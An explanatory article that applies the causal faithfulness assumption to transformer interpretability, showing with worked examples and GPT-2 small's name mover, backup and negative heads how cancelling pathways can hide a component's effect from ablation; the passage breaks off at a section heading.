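# Cancelling pathways in transformers and the causal faithfulness assumption

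## Causal faithfulness, transformer components and ablation

Causal discovery is the part of statistics that tries to work out what causes what from data. Most of its methods assume causal faithfulness, which means that if one variable influences another, the two will show some measurable dependence. The assumption fails when a cause acts on its effect in two ways that cancel out, because the data then show no dependence despite the influence. Researchers who study the insides of language models run into the same problem. These models are transformers, networks in which many components add their outputs to a shared running total, and some components counteract what others add. Removing one of these components may barely change the model's output, even though the component does a great deal.

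### Causal graphs and two assumptions about them

A causal graph consists of variables and arrows between them, with no chain of arrows leading back to its starting point. An arrow from X to Y means that X has an effect on Y that doesn't pass through any other variable in the graph. Each variable has a structural equation that gives its value as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, which represents all the causes the graph leaves out.

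The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the equations with a gas grill. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if pressed, 0 if not), and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame and on whether there is meat on the grill. An intervention on a variable replaces its equation and leaves the others unchanged. Setting the flame to "low" this way changes how the meat turns out but not the position of the gas knob.

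Graphs connect to data through d-separation. A set of known variables d-separates X from Y when every path between them contains either a known variable where two arrowheads do not meet, or a variable where two arrowheads do meet and we know neither it nor anything downstream of it. Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* illustrates the second condition with a bathtub. The rate of inflow and the size of the drain both affect the depth of the water and are independent of each other, but once you know the depth, you can infer something about the inflow from the size of the drain.

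The causal Markov condition is the assumption that every d-separation in the graph appears as an independence in the data. Causal faithfulness is the converse, that every independence in the data comes from a d-separation in the graph. Causal discovery needs both assumptions. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables has no d-separations, so it satisfies the Markov condition whatever the data look like, and that condition alone never justifies removing an arrow. Causal faithfulness does, because it implies that two independent variables have no arrow between them.

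### The birth control pills

The standard counterexample to that inference comes from Germund Hesslow, who published it in 1976 as an objection to theories on which causes raise the probability of their effects. Hitchcock (2003) retells it in *Of Humean Bondage*. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis (blood clots), but they also prevent pregnancy, which is itself a serious risk factor for thrombosis. Among fertile, sexually active women who are young, don't smoke and have no other special risk, preventing pregnancy lowers the chance of a clot more than the pills' direct effect raises it, so the pills lower the overall chance.

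Hitchcock argues that asking whether birth control pills cause or prevent thrombosis conflates two legitimate notions, the component effect along a single route and the net effect of all routes. A woman deciding whether to take the pill needs to know the net effect. A drug company that wants to make a safer pill needs to know the component effect that bypasses pregnancy, because its chemists might be able to remove it.

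In Hitchcock's telling the net effect is preventive, so a survey would still find a dependence. Weinberger points out that the routes might also cancel outright and leave no probabilistic relation between pill and clot. Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, write that version as a linear system, which is easiest to follow with numbers:

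Z = 2X + U

Y = 3Z − 6X + V

To fit the pill story, let X be the dose of the pill, Z protection from pregnancy and Y freedom from clots. U and V are noise terms, independent of X and of each other. Raising X by one unit raises Z by 2, which raises Y by 3 × 2 = 6. The same unit of X also lowers Y by 6 directly. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

Y = 3(2X + U) − 6X + V = 3U + V

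and X has dropped out. X causes Y twice over and is nevertheless fully independent of it, which is a stronger condition than having zero correlation. The graph offers no d-separation to explain this, since both routes from X to Y are open. The independence comes entirely from the coincidence that 6 equals 2 × 3.

It disappears among women with the same value of Z, for whom each extra unit of X goes with a fall of 6 in Y.

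Pathways that nearly cancel cause almost as much trouble in practice. With −5.9 in place of −6, the sum becomes Y = 0.1X + 3U + V, and causal faithfulness strictly holds. But if X, U and V all have variance 1, the correlation between X and Y is only about 0.03, and a researcher would need about 3,800 observations for an even chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers still dispute how often such coincidences arise, and so how safe the assumption is.

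Causal faithfulness can also fail without cancelling paths. Marx and colleagues describe two fair coins and a third variable that records, with occasional errors, whether the coins landed differently. Knowing one coin doesn't help predict the third variable, but knowing both predicts it almost perfectly. This is a case of interaction, because the effect of each coin depends on the other, and their joint effect is more than the sum of their separate effects.

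### What a discovery algorithm does with the pill data

The best-known causal discovery methods work by elimination. As Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) describe in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, the algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes a link whenever a test finds the two variables independent, either on their own or with other variables held fixed.

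Give such an algorithm unlimited data from the two equations above. X and Z are dependent, with or without Y held fixed, so that link survives, and so does the link between Z and Y for the same reason. X and Y are independent, so the algorithm deletes the link between them. It then has to decide which way the remaining arrows point. X and Y are independent on their own and dependent given Z, which is the bathtub pattern, and under causal faithfulness only one arrangement of two links produces it:

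X → Z ← Y

This graph wrongly omits the direct arrow from X to Y and reverses the arrow between Z and Y, so freedom from clots appears as a cause of protection from pregnancy. Anyone who relied on the graph would predict that changing Z has no effect on Y, but each one-unit change in Z changes Y by 3.

More data of the same kind can't correct the error. As Marx and colleagues explain, the wrong graph implies exactly the independence found in the data, so no test of independence among the three variables can detect the error. (Some cancellations along longer routes can be detected, for instance when a fourth variable lies between Z and Y.) An experiment that sets Z would reveal the error. If an experiment set only X, Z would still rise, but the two contributions to Y would cancel and the experiment would show no effect. Experiments on a single transformer component can show no effect for the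 same reason.

### A transformer as a causal graph

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At every position in the text it keeps a vector, a list of several hundred or thousand numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the starting vector plus everything the components have added so far.

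No component can overwrite the residual stream, so a component can remove earlier information only by adding roughly the negative of that information. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and neurons do this.

Attention heads move information from one position to another. Two matrices describe what a head does. The QK matrix determines where the head attends. It compares the current position with the available positions and produces the attention pattern, a set of weights that sum to one. The OV matrix determines what the head writes, by turning the content of the attended positions into a vector to add at the current one. Because the two matrices are separate, a head that attends to a name can either raise or lower that name's score. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up. The other kind of component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works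 on each position separately.

After the last layer comes a final normalisation, which rescales the stream to a standard size. One last matrix, the unembedding, then converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher predicted probability. Put together:

logits = unembedding × normalise(starting vector + all head outputs + all MLP outputs)

Without the normalisation, each component's own contribution to a logit would be a separate term in a sum, and two contributions of opposite sign would cancel just as 6 and −6 do in the pill equations. The normalisation's scaling factor depends on the whole stream, so removing one component also slightly rescales the contributions of all the others.

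This makes the transformer a causal graph in the sense defined earlier. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version, in which the nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an arrow runs from one component to another when the second reads what the first wrote to the residual stream. The structural equations are the network's own computations. They contain no noise, so all the variation comes from using different prompts.

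Even a small model has many routes through such a graph. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. These 144 heads form 9,504 pairs in which the first head could feed the second, not counting the MLPs. Researchers label the heads by layer and index, both counted from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

### The indirect object identification task

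Much of the evidence on cancelling components comes from testing this model on one task, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) call indirect object identification, or IOI, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. In a typical example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent reader continues with "Mary". They built a large set of such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A simple procedure solves all of them: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

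The model's score is its logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". This measure ignores anything that raises both logits equally, such as a general expectation that a name comes next. It also converts directly into odds. Over 100,000 examples the mean logit difference was 3.56, and a sentence with exactly that value gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". The model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of cases.

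Three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, account for most of the visible effect at the end of this computation. They attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output, so Wang and colleagues call them name mover heads. Two other late heads, 10.7 and 11.10, are negative heads, meaning that they lower the score of the same name.

### Ablation and the effects it measures

To find out what a component contributes, researchers ablate it, meaning they replace its output and measure how the model's output changes. In causal graph terms, this is an intervention because it overwrites one equation and leaves the others unchanged. Researchers commonly choose one of three replacements for the output.

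Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. It's simple, but the component may never normally produce that value. Later components may rely on its usual average as a constant, so the ablation can do damage unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and used mean ablation instead, which replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. Their reference sentences keep the grammar of the IOI templates but use three unrelated names, so that no single name is the right answer. A head's average output over these sentences still carries the information that a name belongs at that position, but not which name.

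Resampling ablation replaces a component's value with the value it takes on another input. The replacement is therefore always a value the model really produces, but the result depends on which input is drawn, so researchers average over many. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that the choice of ablation method can change which components an analysis picks out, even for the same model and task.

A second choice is whether to let later components respond to the ablation. The total effect of altering a component is the change in the model's output when all later components can respond. The direct effect is the change through the component's own write to the output, with all later components held at their original values. In the pill equations, raising X by one has a direct effect of −6 on Y and a total effect of zero.

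The same can happen between heads. Suppose head A adds 2.0 to the logit difference, and a later head B reads A's output and subtracts 1.5 because of it. Ablating A has a direct effect of −2.0, but B also stops subtracting 1.5, so the total effect is only −0.5. An analyst who measured only the total effect would conclude that A is a minor component.

Papers differ in which components they hold fixed when measuring direct effects, so comparing their numbers requires checking this first. Wang and colleagues use path patching, which substitutes a head's output from another prompt along chosen routes only. Their direct routes to the logits avoid other attention heads but may pass through later MLPs, so their direct effects include those MLPs' responses. Under the stricter definition above, the MLPs stay fixed too.

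Researchers can also transplant values between two runs of the model in either direction. They first run the model on a clean prompt, such as the sentence about Mary and John, and then on a corrupted prompt that lacks the relevant information, perhaps because the names are different. A third run combines activations from the first two. In noising, researchers put a corrupted activation (a component's output on the corrupted prompt) into the clean run and see whether the behaviour breaks, which tests whether the component is necessary. Resampling ablation is a form of noising when the replacement activation comes from the corrupted prompt. In denoising, researchers put a clean activation into the corrupted run and see whether the behaviour returns, which tests whether the component is sufficient.

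Noising and denoising can disagree without either test being wrong. If either of two heads is enough to produce the correct name, noising one changes nothing because the other still produces it, while denoising one restores the answer.

### Circuits and the other kind of faithfulness

Many such experiments aim to find a circuit, a part of the model's graph that is responsible for some behaviour. For the IOI task, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. Each head matters only at certain positions in the sentence, and the circuit contains 1.1% of all head-position pairs. To test the circuit, they mean-ablated every head outside it, left the MLPs and normalisations in place, and measured the remaining logit difference. This was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit retained 87% of the original performance.

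"Faithfulness" has two unrelated meanings in the study of cancelling components, so each needs its full name. Causal faithfulness is the assumption that every independence in the data follows from the causal graph, so that no real link is hidden by coincidence. Circuit faithfulness, the sense used in most work on circuits, measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. Its value depends on the task, the score and the kind of ablation.

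## What cancellation breaks when the network's graph is already known

Unlike the researcher with the pill data, who had to infer the arrows, someone studying a transformer can read them off the model's code, so no coincidence in the data can hide that one head feeds another. But the code doesn't show which of the thousands of arrows matter for a given behaviour, such as completing the sentence about Mary and John. Researchers mostly use ablation to find out. Cancellation can mislead them too, but their inference is different and rests on a different form of the causal faithfulness assumption.

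### The observational and the interventional form

The usual form of causal faithfulness concerns independences in observed data. Transformers violate it almost everywhere, whether or not anything cancels, because they are deterministic. Once the prompt is fixed, every activation is a constant, and a constant is independent of everything. Any two heads are therefore independent given the prompt, even when one reads the other's output directly and nothing d-separates them. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post about choosing between rival circuits, concludes that no causal graph over a network's activations can satisfy the assumption. The post also says that determinism breaks d-separation, which goes a little too far, because the causal Markov condition still holds and only its converse, faithfulness, fails.

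This isn't a serious problem for circuit researchers, because they don't infer causal arrows from correlations between activations. They rely on the interventional form of causal faithfulness, the assumption that if a path leads from a component to the output, an ablation that changes the component also changes the output. So when ablating a component has no effect, they usually conclude that it has no active path, meaning one that carries the behaviour under study. In *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026) credit a formal version to Chevalley, Schwab and Mehrjou (2025), under which an intervention on a variable must change every variable downstream of it.

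Inferring a path from an effect does not require the faithfulness assumption. Ablating a component can only change what lies downstream of it, a property that Mazaheri and colleagues call intervention locality. So if ablating a head changes the output, at least one path from that head carries an effect. If the output doesn't change, the head may have no such path, or it may have two that cancel.

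### A three-node example

Suppose component M adds 3 to the logit difference, Y. A later component N, a suppressor, reads what M wrote and writes −0.9 times that amount. For simplicity, nothing else contributes to Y, and the final normalisation has no effect.

M = 3

N = −0.9M = −2.7

Y = M + N = 0.3

| Intervention | M | N | Y | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −2.7 | 0.3 | |
| Ablate M | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
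| Ablate N | 3 | 0 | 3 | +2.7 |
| Ablate M with N frozen | 0 | −2.7 | −2.7 | −3 |

Ablating M costs only 0.3 when N can respond and 3 when it can't, so M's direct effect is ten times its total effect.

It's easy to assume that both members of a cancelling pair disappear from view, but only M does. Ablating M also removes N's response to M, so the two changes nearly cancel. Ablating N leaves M as it was, nothing offsets the change, and the logit difference jumps from 0.3 to 3. The suppressor is easy to find, and the component it suppresses goes missing. (N can still drop out of an analysis for another reason, if the analyst only looks for components whose removal lowers the score.)

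How much the suppressor masks M's contribution depends on its strength, s. With N = −sM, ablating M changes Y by −3(1 − s), and ablating N changes it by 3s. At s = 1, the interventional form fails because M has two paths to Y but no total effect on it. At s = 0.9, the form strictly holds, but ranking components by total effect will put M near the bottom. At s = 1.2, ablating M raises Y by 0.6, so M looks harmful although its direct contribution is positive.

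Choosing another replacement value for M doesn't help. Replacing M's value of 3 with an average of 2 lowers Y by 0.1 in total and by 1 along the direct route, which is the same ratio.

Zhang and Spirtes (2008), in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, draw the same distinction between direct and total causes. At s = 1, M is a direct cause of Y because changing M while holding N fixed changes Y, but it is not a total cause because changing M without fixing N leaves Y unchanged.

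### Other reasons for a null result

An ablation can show little or no effect for several reasons, which are easy to confuse. They differ in which components they cause ablation to miss, and only some involve cancellation.

| Case | Example | What single ablations miss | Does the interventional form fail strictly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two paths from one component | M = 3, N = −0.9M, Y = M + N | M | Only if the paths cancel exactly |
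| Two components with opposite signs | P = 3, Q = −2.7, Y = P + Q | Neither | No |
| Redundancy | A = 3, B = 3, Y = the larger of the two | A and B | Yes |
| Preemption | M = 3, R = 2.7 − 0.9M, Y = M + R | R, and most of M's effect | For M, only if R makes up the whole loss |
| A path that doesn't pass on the change | G shifts a neuron's input from −2 to −5, and the neuron outputs zero either way | G | Yes |
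| Opposite signs on different prompts | H adds 2 on half of the prompts and subtracts 2 on the rest | H, in the average | Not on any single prompt |

When two components write opposite amounts and neither reads what the other writes, ablating each one separately reveals its effect. Ablating P lowers the output by 3, and ablating Q raises it by 2.7. Ablating both at once mostly hides these effects, because the output falls by only 0.3. The same happens when ablating an earlier component on which both depend entirely, since that component, like M, has two paths of opposite sign. In GPT-2 small, name mover head 10.0 and negative head 10.7 are in the same layer, so neither can read what the other writes there. But ablating all of that layer's attention would remove both contributions, and the two changes would partly offset each other.

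*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses two further cases long familiar to philosophers. One is overdetermination, in which several causes are each sufficient for the same effect. For example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. In Mueller's network version, two neurons each push a third close to its maximum, so removing one hardly matters and single ablations miss both. Nothing cancels, because neither neuron opposes the other, but the interventional form of faithfulness still fails if the maximum is completely flat. Mueller adds that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although looser kinds of redundancy are common. Parallel causes in these networks usually add up, so each has a measurable share of the effect.

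The other case is preemption, in which one cause keeps another from acting. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Mueller classes backup heads, which contribute more once another head is gone, as preemption. In the table's example, the backup R writes nothing while M is intact, so ablating R changes nothing. That result is correct for the intact model, but it doesn't show what R does without M. Ablating M raises R to 2.7, so Y falls only from 3 to 2.7. Mueller writes that simple ablations would find the first cause and miss the backup, but they would miss the first cause too if the backup made up the whole loss.

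M's total effect is 0.3 with either the backup, R, or the suppressor, N. R and N differ only by a constant of 2.7, so they respond identically when M's signal disappears. Both are counterweights, components whose contribution falls as an earlier component's signal rises. Preemption is therefore also a kind of cancellation for M, because M adds 3 directly while keeping R from adding 2.7. Only the removal of R involves no cancellation. Ablating M alone can't distinguish suppression from backup, but ablating the counterweight can, because removing N raises Y by 2.7 and removing R does nothing.

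A single path can also fail to pass on a change. Zhang and Spirtes take an example from McDermott in which a dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so he presses the detonator with his left. The bite affects which hand he uses, and pressing the detonator causes the explosion, but the explosion would have happened without the bite. Similarly, if a neuron outputs zero for every negative input, a head can shift the neuron's input from −2 to −5 without changing its output.

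In such cases the null result is correct about the output, but Mueller argues that requiring an effect on the output excludes components that explain how an intermediate result is produced. He uses a circuit for continuing numbered lists that Marks and colleagues found in Pythia 70M, a very small language model. The circuit consists of features, interpretable parts into which an auxiliary network decomposes the activations. It contains a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that feeds this feature. Mueller reran the method with this feature's activation as the target instead of the logit difference. The new circuit included features that detect particular numbers, then features for lists of numbers, then features for increasing sequences. This is one feature in one small model, and Mueller labelled the parts by hand, but here a search based on the output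 missed the steps that lead up to a component.

Averaging over prompts can hide a head's effect even if ablating the head changes the output every time. A head that adds 2 to the output on half of the prompts and subtracts 2 on the rest has an average effect of zero. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (Soares, Koukorinis et al., 2026) describes a similar pattern in observational data, where an association in one hidden subgroup cancels an association in another. The problem is easy to check for in a network because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the ablation, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. In this example, averaging the size of each change, ignoring its sign, gives 2 instead of zero.

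### Is exact cancellation too unlikely to matter?

The standard defence of causal faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines prove this for linear models in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*. They treat a model's parameters as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. In the three-node graph, let a be the strength of the link from M to Y, b that of the link from M to N, and c that of the link from N to Y. M's two paths cancel when a = −bc. The points that satisfy this equation form a curved sheet in three-dimensional space, which has zero volume, or "measure zero". If the three strengths are drawn at random from a smooth distribution, the probability that they fall on this sheet is therefore zero. Marx and colleagues cite a 1995 proof by Meek that covers discrete variables as well.

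The argument is convincing for exact cancellation between paths, because a trained network would need s to equal exactly 1. But redundancy and the dog bite case don't depend on a numerical coincidence. Zhang and Spirtes trace the dog bite case to the choice of variables rather than to special parameter values.

The proof also doesn't rule out near-cancellation. If a, b and c are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the chance of exact cancellation is zero, but in about 3% of draws the direct effect has a magnitude of at least 0.3 while the total effect has a magnitude below 0.1. This figure is for a single triangle of variables, and larger graphs have many more places where near-cancellation can occur.

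A limited sample can miss the weak dependence that a near-cancellation leaves, so statisticians often need a stricter assumption called strong faithfulness. It requires that, whenever a set of variables fails to d-separate two others, the correlation that remains between those two when the set is held constant exceeds some threshold λ in absolute value. With λ = 0 this is ordinary causal faithfulness, at least for linear models. A higher λ makes the dependences easier to detect but excludes more models.

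Uhler and colleagues proved in 2013 that, for linear models and a fixed λ, the share that meets strong faithfulness shrinks exponentially as the graph gets larger and denser. Every pair of variables, combined with every set to hold constant, has its own surface of exact cancellation. Strong faithfulness rules out a layer around each surface, and together these layers take up most of the parameter space. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (Olko, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) cites this proof and reports the same pattern in simulated nonlinear models. Even with six variables that had one neighbour each on average, only about half of the models met the standard at λ = 0.03, and 20% did at λ = 0.1.

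In a transformer, a researcher can measure M's total effect of 0.3 on a prompt to many decimal places, so sampling error isn't the main obstacle. The cut-off below which an analyst treats a component as irrelevant takes the place of λ. Mueller notes that methods for finding circuits often set such a cut-off, somewhat arbitrarily, and so turn continuous effects into a yes-or-no graph. M disappears from that graph whenever its effect falls below the cut-off, even if the effect isn't zero, and the measure-zero argument doesn't show that this is rare.

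One could instead assume that large effects never cancel to leave small ones. Soares and colleagues discuss a version of this assumption, Zhang and Spirtes's k-Constraint, which requires the correlation between two variables to be at least a fixed fraction of the causal effect. For ablations, the analogous assumption would be that a component's total effect is at least, say, half its direct effect. A suppressor like N violates this assumption, because M's total effect is only a tenth of its direct effect. Soares and colleagues propose learning how strongly associations limit causal effects by studying similar problems where experiments have already measured the effects. Circuit researchers could try the same with components whose direct and total effects they have both measured, but the limit might not carry over to another model or task.

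### Systems that cancel for a reason

The other reply to the measure-zero argument disputes the idea of a random draw. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, compares cancelling systems to rational numbers, which also have measure zero among the real numbers. A number drawn at random from the number line is almost certain to be irrational, but people use rational numbers constantly because they don't choose their numbers at random.

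Her main example is a sea slug that lives in estuaries, where salinity varies widely. External salinity affects the ion balance of the slug's cells in several ways, but two ion pumps in the muscle cells compensate for each other and keep the balance steady. Within the normal range of salinity, ion balance is therefore independent of external salinity, even though the two are causally connected. Slugs with badly matched pumps would have died early, so selection favoured parameter values that count as freak cases in the measure-zero argument. Weinberger reports a parallel argument from Cartwright and Hoover about economic policy, where a policymaker may try to make two paths cancel. Mazaheri and colleagues give a genetic version in which one gene stabilises the expression of another when a third gene's activity drops.

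This sort of regulation is also harder to expose than a coincidental cancellation. If contributions of 3 and −3 cancel by coincidence, they stop cancelling as soon as one of them changes. The slug's pumps adjust as the salinity changes, and the suppressor N similarly adjusts to M. If M wrote 6 on another prompt, N would write −5.4, and M's total effect would still be a tenth of its direct effect. Testing prompts on which M is stronger or weaker won't change that ratio.

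Training selects a network's weights, so they aren't drawn at random either. Andersen's argument carries over if training favours offsetting components the way survival favoured well-matched pumps. Whether it does is an empirical question. The measure-zero theorem can't settle this because it assumes smoothly distributed parameters, and that assumption is what is in dispute for a trained network.

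### Which violations show up in observational data

Zhang and Spirtes ask whether a researcher who doesn't know the graph could still notice that causal faithfulness has failed. They call a violation detectable if the independences in the data don't match the d-separations of any graph, because then the assumption must be false whatever the true graph is. The violation in the dog bite case is detectable, and so is the one produced by a thermostat, which makes the temperature in the distant future independent of whether the furnace is on now. The violation in the three-variable pill case is not detectable.

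Zhang and Spirtes prove that every undetectable violation of faithfulness involves a triangle, meaning three variables that are all directly linked to one another, with some cancellation among their connections. The proof assumes the causal Markov condition and that deleting any arrow from the true graph would violate that condition. They infer that undetectable violations are less likely in sparse graphs, which contain few triangles.

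A transformer's graph is nearly as dense as a graph can be. In GPT-2 small, whenever one head can feed another, the two form a triangle with the output, just as M, N and Y do. Because there are so many triangles, and because determinism already breaks the observational form, statistics on activations alone are a poor way to look for hidden components.

Knowing the graph helps a great deal, however. Andersen observes that the right intervention could expose a near-cancellation, but that scientists would need the graph to know which intervention to make. Circuit researchers have the graph, which biologists usually lack, so they know which later components could be offsetting M and can freeze them.

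### Discovery from interventions alone

Mazaheri and colleagues work out what interventions can achieve without ruling out cancellation. Intervening on one variable at a time isn't enough, as the three-node example with s = 1 shows. They therefore intervene on several variables at once and replace the interventional form of the faithfulness assumption with a weaker one.

The new assumption, called intervention-immediacy faithfulness, requires an intervention on a variable to change its most immediate children. These are the variables that the first variable affects directly and by no other path, so no second path can cancel the effect. In the three-node graph, N is a most immediate child of M, but Y isn't, because M also reaches Y through N. The requirement also applies after a researcher has fixed other variables by intervention. Once N is fixed, M has only its direct path to Y, so Y becomes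 a most immediate child of M and an intervention on M has to change it.

Their algorithm has two steps, which are easy to follow with exact cancellation, N = −M:

1. Intervene on each variable alone and record what changes. Intervening on M changes N but not Y, and intervening on N changes Y. The algorithm chains these results, concludes that Y lies downstream of M, and draws a provisional arrow from every variable to everything downstream of it, including one from M to Y.
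2. Test each provisional arrow by fixing the other possible causes of its target and then intervening on its source. With N fixed at zero, ablating M takes Y from 3 to 0, so the arrow from M to Y stays. If Y hadn't moved, the algorithm would have deleted the arrow.

The first step still works when the direct comparison of M and Y finds nothing, because the change in N is enough to show that M is upstream.

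Mazaheri and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the whole graph if their assumption holds and no unmeasured variable affects two of the measured ones. The number of interventions grows with the square of the number of variables. The largest interventions act on all variables but one at once, though graphs with few alternative routes need much smaller ones. If researchers can't intervene on enough variables at once, the algorithm may keep arrows that aren't real, but it never deletes a real one. For example, with only single-variable interventions, it can't tell whether a chain from M through N to Y also has a direct arrow from M to Y.

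In linear models, the version of the assumption based on comparing averages fails only when some link is weaker than the detection threshold. The volume of parameter space that violates it therefore grows at most linearly with the number of links. The volume that violates strong faithfulness can grow exponentially.

The study also included simulations of random graphs with 10 variables and about 25 links. With very strong interventions on as many variables as needed, the recovered graphs differed from the true ones by about 4 links. In simulations with built-in cancellation, two established methods that also use independence tests got about 15 to 19 links wrong, while the new method recovered most of the structure. The advantage disappeared when interventions shifted a variable by only one standard deviation of the noise.

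Transformers suit this method better than most systems do because they have no unmeasured components and researchers can overwrite any activation. Since the wiring is known, only the second step is of interest. Applying that step to M with every later component fixed nearly matches the definition of a direct effect, except that a direct effect holds later components at their original values, while the algorithm sets them by intervention. Both give 3 in the example because the example is linear. In a real network they can disagree, since one component's influence may depend on the values of the others.

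The theorems protect against cancelling paths but not against redundant components, because redundancy can violate even the weaker assumption, intervention-immediacy faithfulness. Suppose A and B each suffice to hold Y at its maximum, and A reaches Y by a single path. Y is then a most immediate child of A, but ablating A alone does not change Y.

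## How negative heads cancel the heads they oppose in GPT-2 small

In GPT-2 small, the name mover heads behave much like M in the three-node example, and the negative heads behave much like N. Wang and colleagues found both kinds of head in 2022, and *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained what the negative heads do. This is the most studied case of cancellation in a language model, but the model is old and, with about 124 million parameters, tiny by the standards of 2026.

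### Tracing the circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first used path patching to measure each head's direct effect on the logit difference at the sentence's last position, where the model has to predict "Mary". They took the replacement outputs from the same sentence with three unrelated names and averaged the change over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

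Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect on the logit difference. Patching any of the three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) lowered it, and patching either negative head (10.7 or 11.10) raised it. Because the other heads couldn't respond to the patch, no later head could mask the contribution of an earlier one.

The name movers put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary", and the more they attend to a name, the more they raise its logit. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP and passed it through the head's OV matrix and the unembedding, as if the head attended only to that position. The copy score is the share of cases in which the name's logit was among the five highest. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

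With the sign of their OV matrices reversed, the negative heads scored 98% on the same test, against 12% for an average head, so they lower the logits of the names they attend to about as reliably as the name movers raise them. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classified all five heads the same way using only their weights.

The rest of the circuit explains why the name movers copy "Mary". Four heads in layers 7 and 8 (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, with S for the subject, John. Seven earlier heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and two more give some of those seven information about which token came before. These bring the circuit's total to 18 heads, and Wang and colleagues found the remaining eight only after removing the name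 movers.

### Removing the name movers

To check whether they had missed any copies, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching with those heads missing and found that the outputs of other heads had changed. Both negative heads subtracted less, and 10.7 had begun to contribute positively. Several heads that had contributed only a little became the main contributors.

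Wang and colleagues named eight of these the backup name mover heads. They took every head outside the other groups whose direct effect after the knockout exceeded 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary. The label is loose, because only four of the eight behave like name movers. The others copy both names equally, favour "John", or attend to "John" and lower its logit.

They also removed heads from their 26-head circuit while mean-ablating everything outside it:

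| Heads removed from the circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 2.62 |
| 9.9 | 2.26 |
| 9.9 and 10.0 | 1.91 |
| 9.9, 10.0 and 9.6 | 2.11 |
| 10.7 | 3.27 |
| 11.10 | 3.13 |
| 10.7 and 11.10 | 4.07 |

The starting value of 2.62 differs from the 3.10 that follows from the paper's headline figures for the same circuit, so the numbers in this series are best compared only with one another.

Removing head 9.6 after the other two name movers raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, although 9.6's direct effect is positive. This resembles the three-node example with s = 1.2, where the response to an ablation is larger than the ablation's direct effect. The table doesn't show which of the remaining components overcompensated. An analyst with only this comparison would conclude that 9.6 hurts performance on the task.

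The two negative heads also mask each other. Removing 10.7 alone adds 0.65 and removing 11.10 alone adds 0.51, but removing both adds 1.45, which is 0.29 more than the sum of the separate effects. Once 10.7 is gone, removing 11.10 adds 0.80 instead of 0.51. Ablating 10.7 alone therefore understates its effect, because 11.10 compensates for part of it.

Wang and colleagues could not explain why the negative heads subtract less once the name movers are removed. They guessed that the compensation in general came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so might favor spare capacity. McDougall and colleagues studied the negative heads on ordinary text and found a more specific explanation for them.

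### Copy suppression step by step

They concentrated on head 10.7, which they write as L10H7. *All's Fair in Love and Love*, their summary for a general audience, illustrates its effect with the sentence "All's fair in love and war". If you ablate the head, the model completes the sentence with "love" instead of "war". With the head in place, three things happen:

1. Earlier components predict that the token after "and" will be "love", which has already appeared in the sentence. They write this prediction into the residual stream at "and".
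2. Head 10.7 reads the stream at "and" and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head's OV matrix turns what it finds there into an output that lowers the logit of "love", and "war" comes out ahead.

McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. It does not depend on information about names or who gave what to whom. In "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords", it stops the model from repeating "Adobe" a third time.

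To see how often head 10.7 does this, they sampled predictions on OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. They drew from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which account for half of its total benefit to the model. They counted a case as copy suppression if a token already in the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions just before the head, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. In the sample, 80% of cases qualified.

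Most of head 10.7's effect on the model's predictions goes directly to the output, so the tests that follow can measure what the head writes without tracking how later components use it.

### Testing what the head writes

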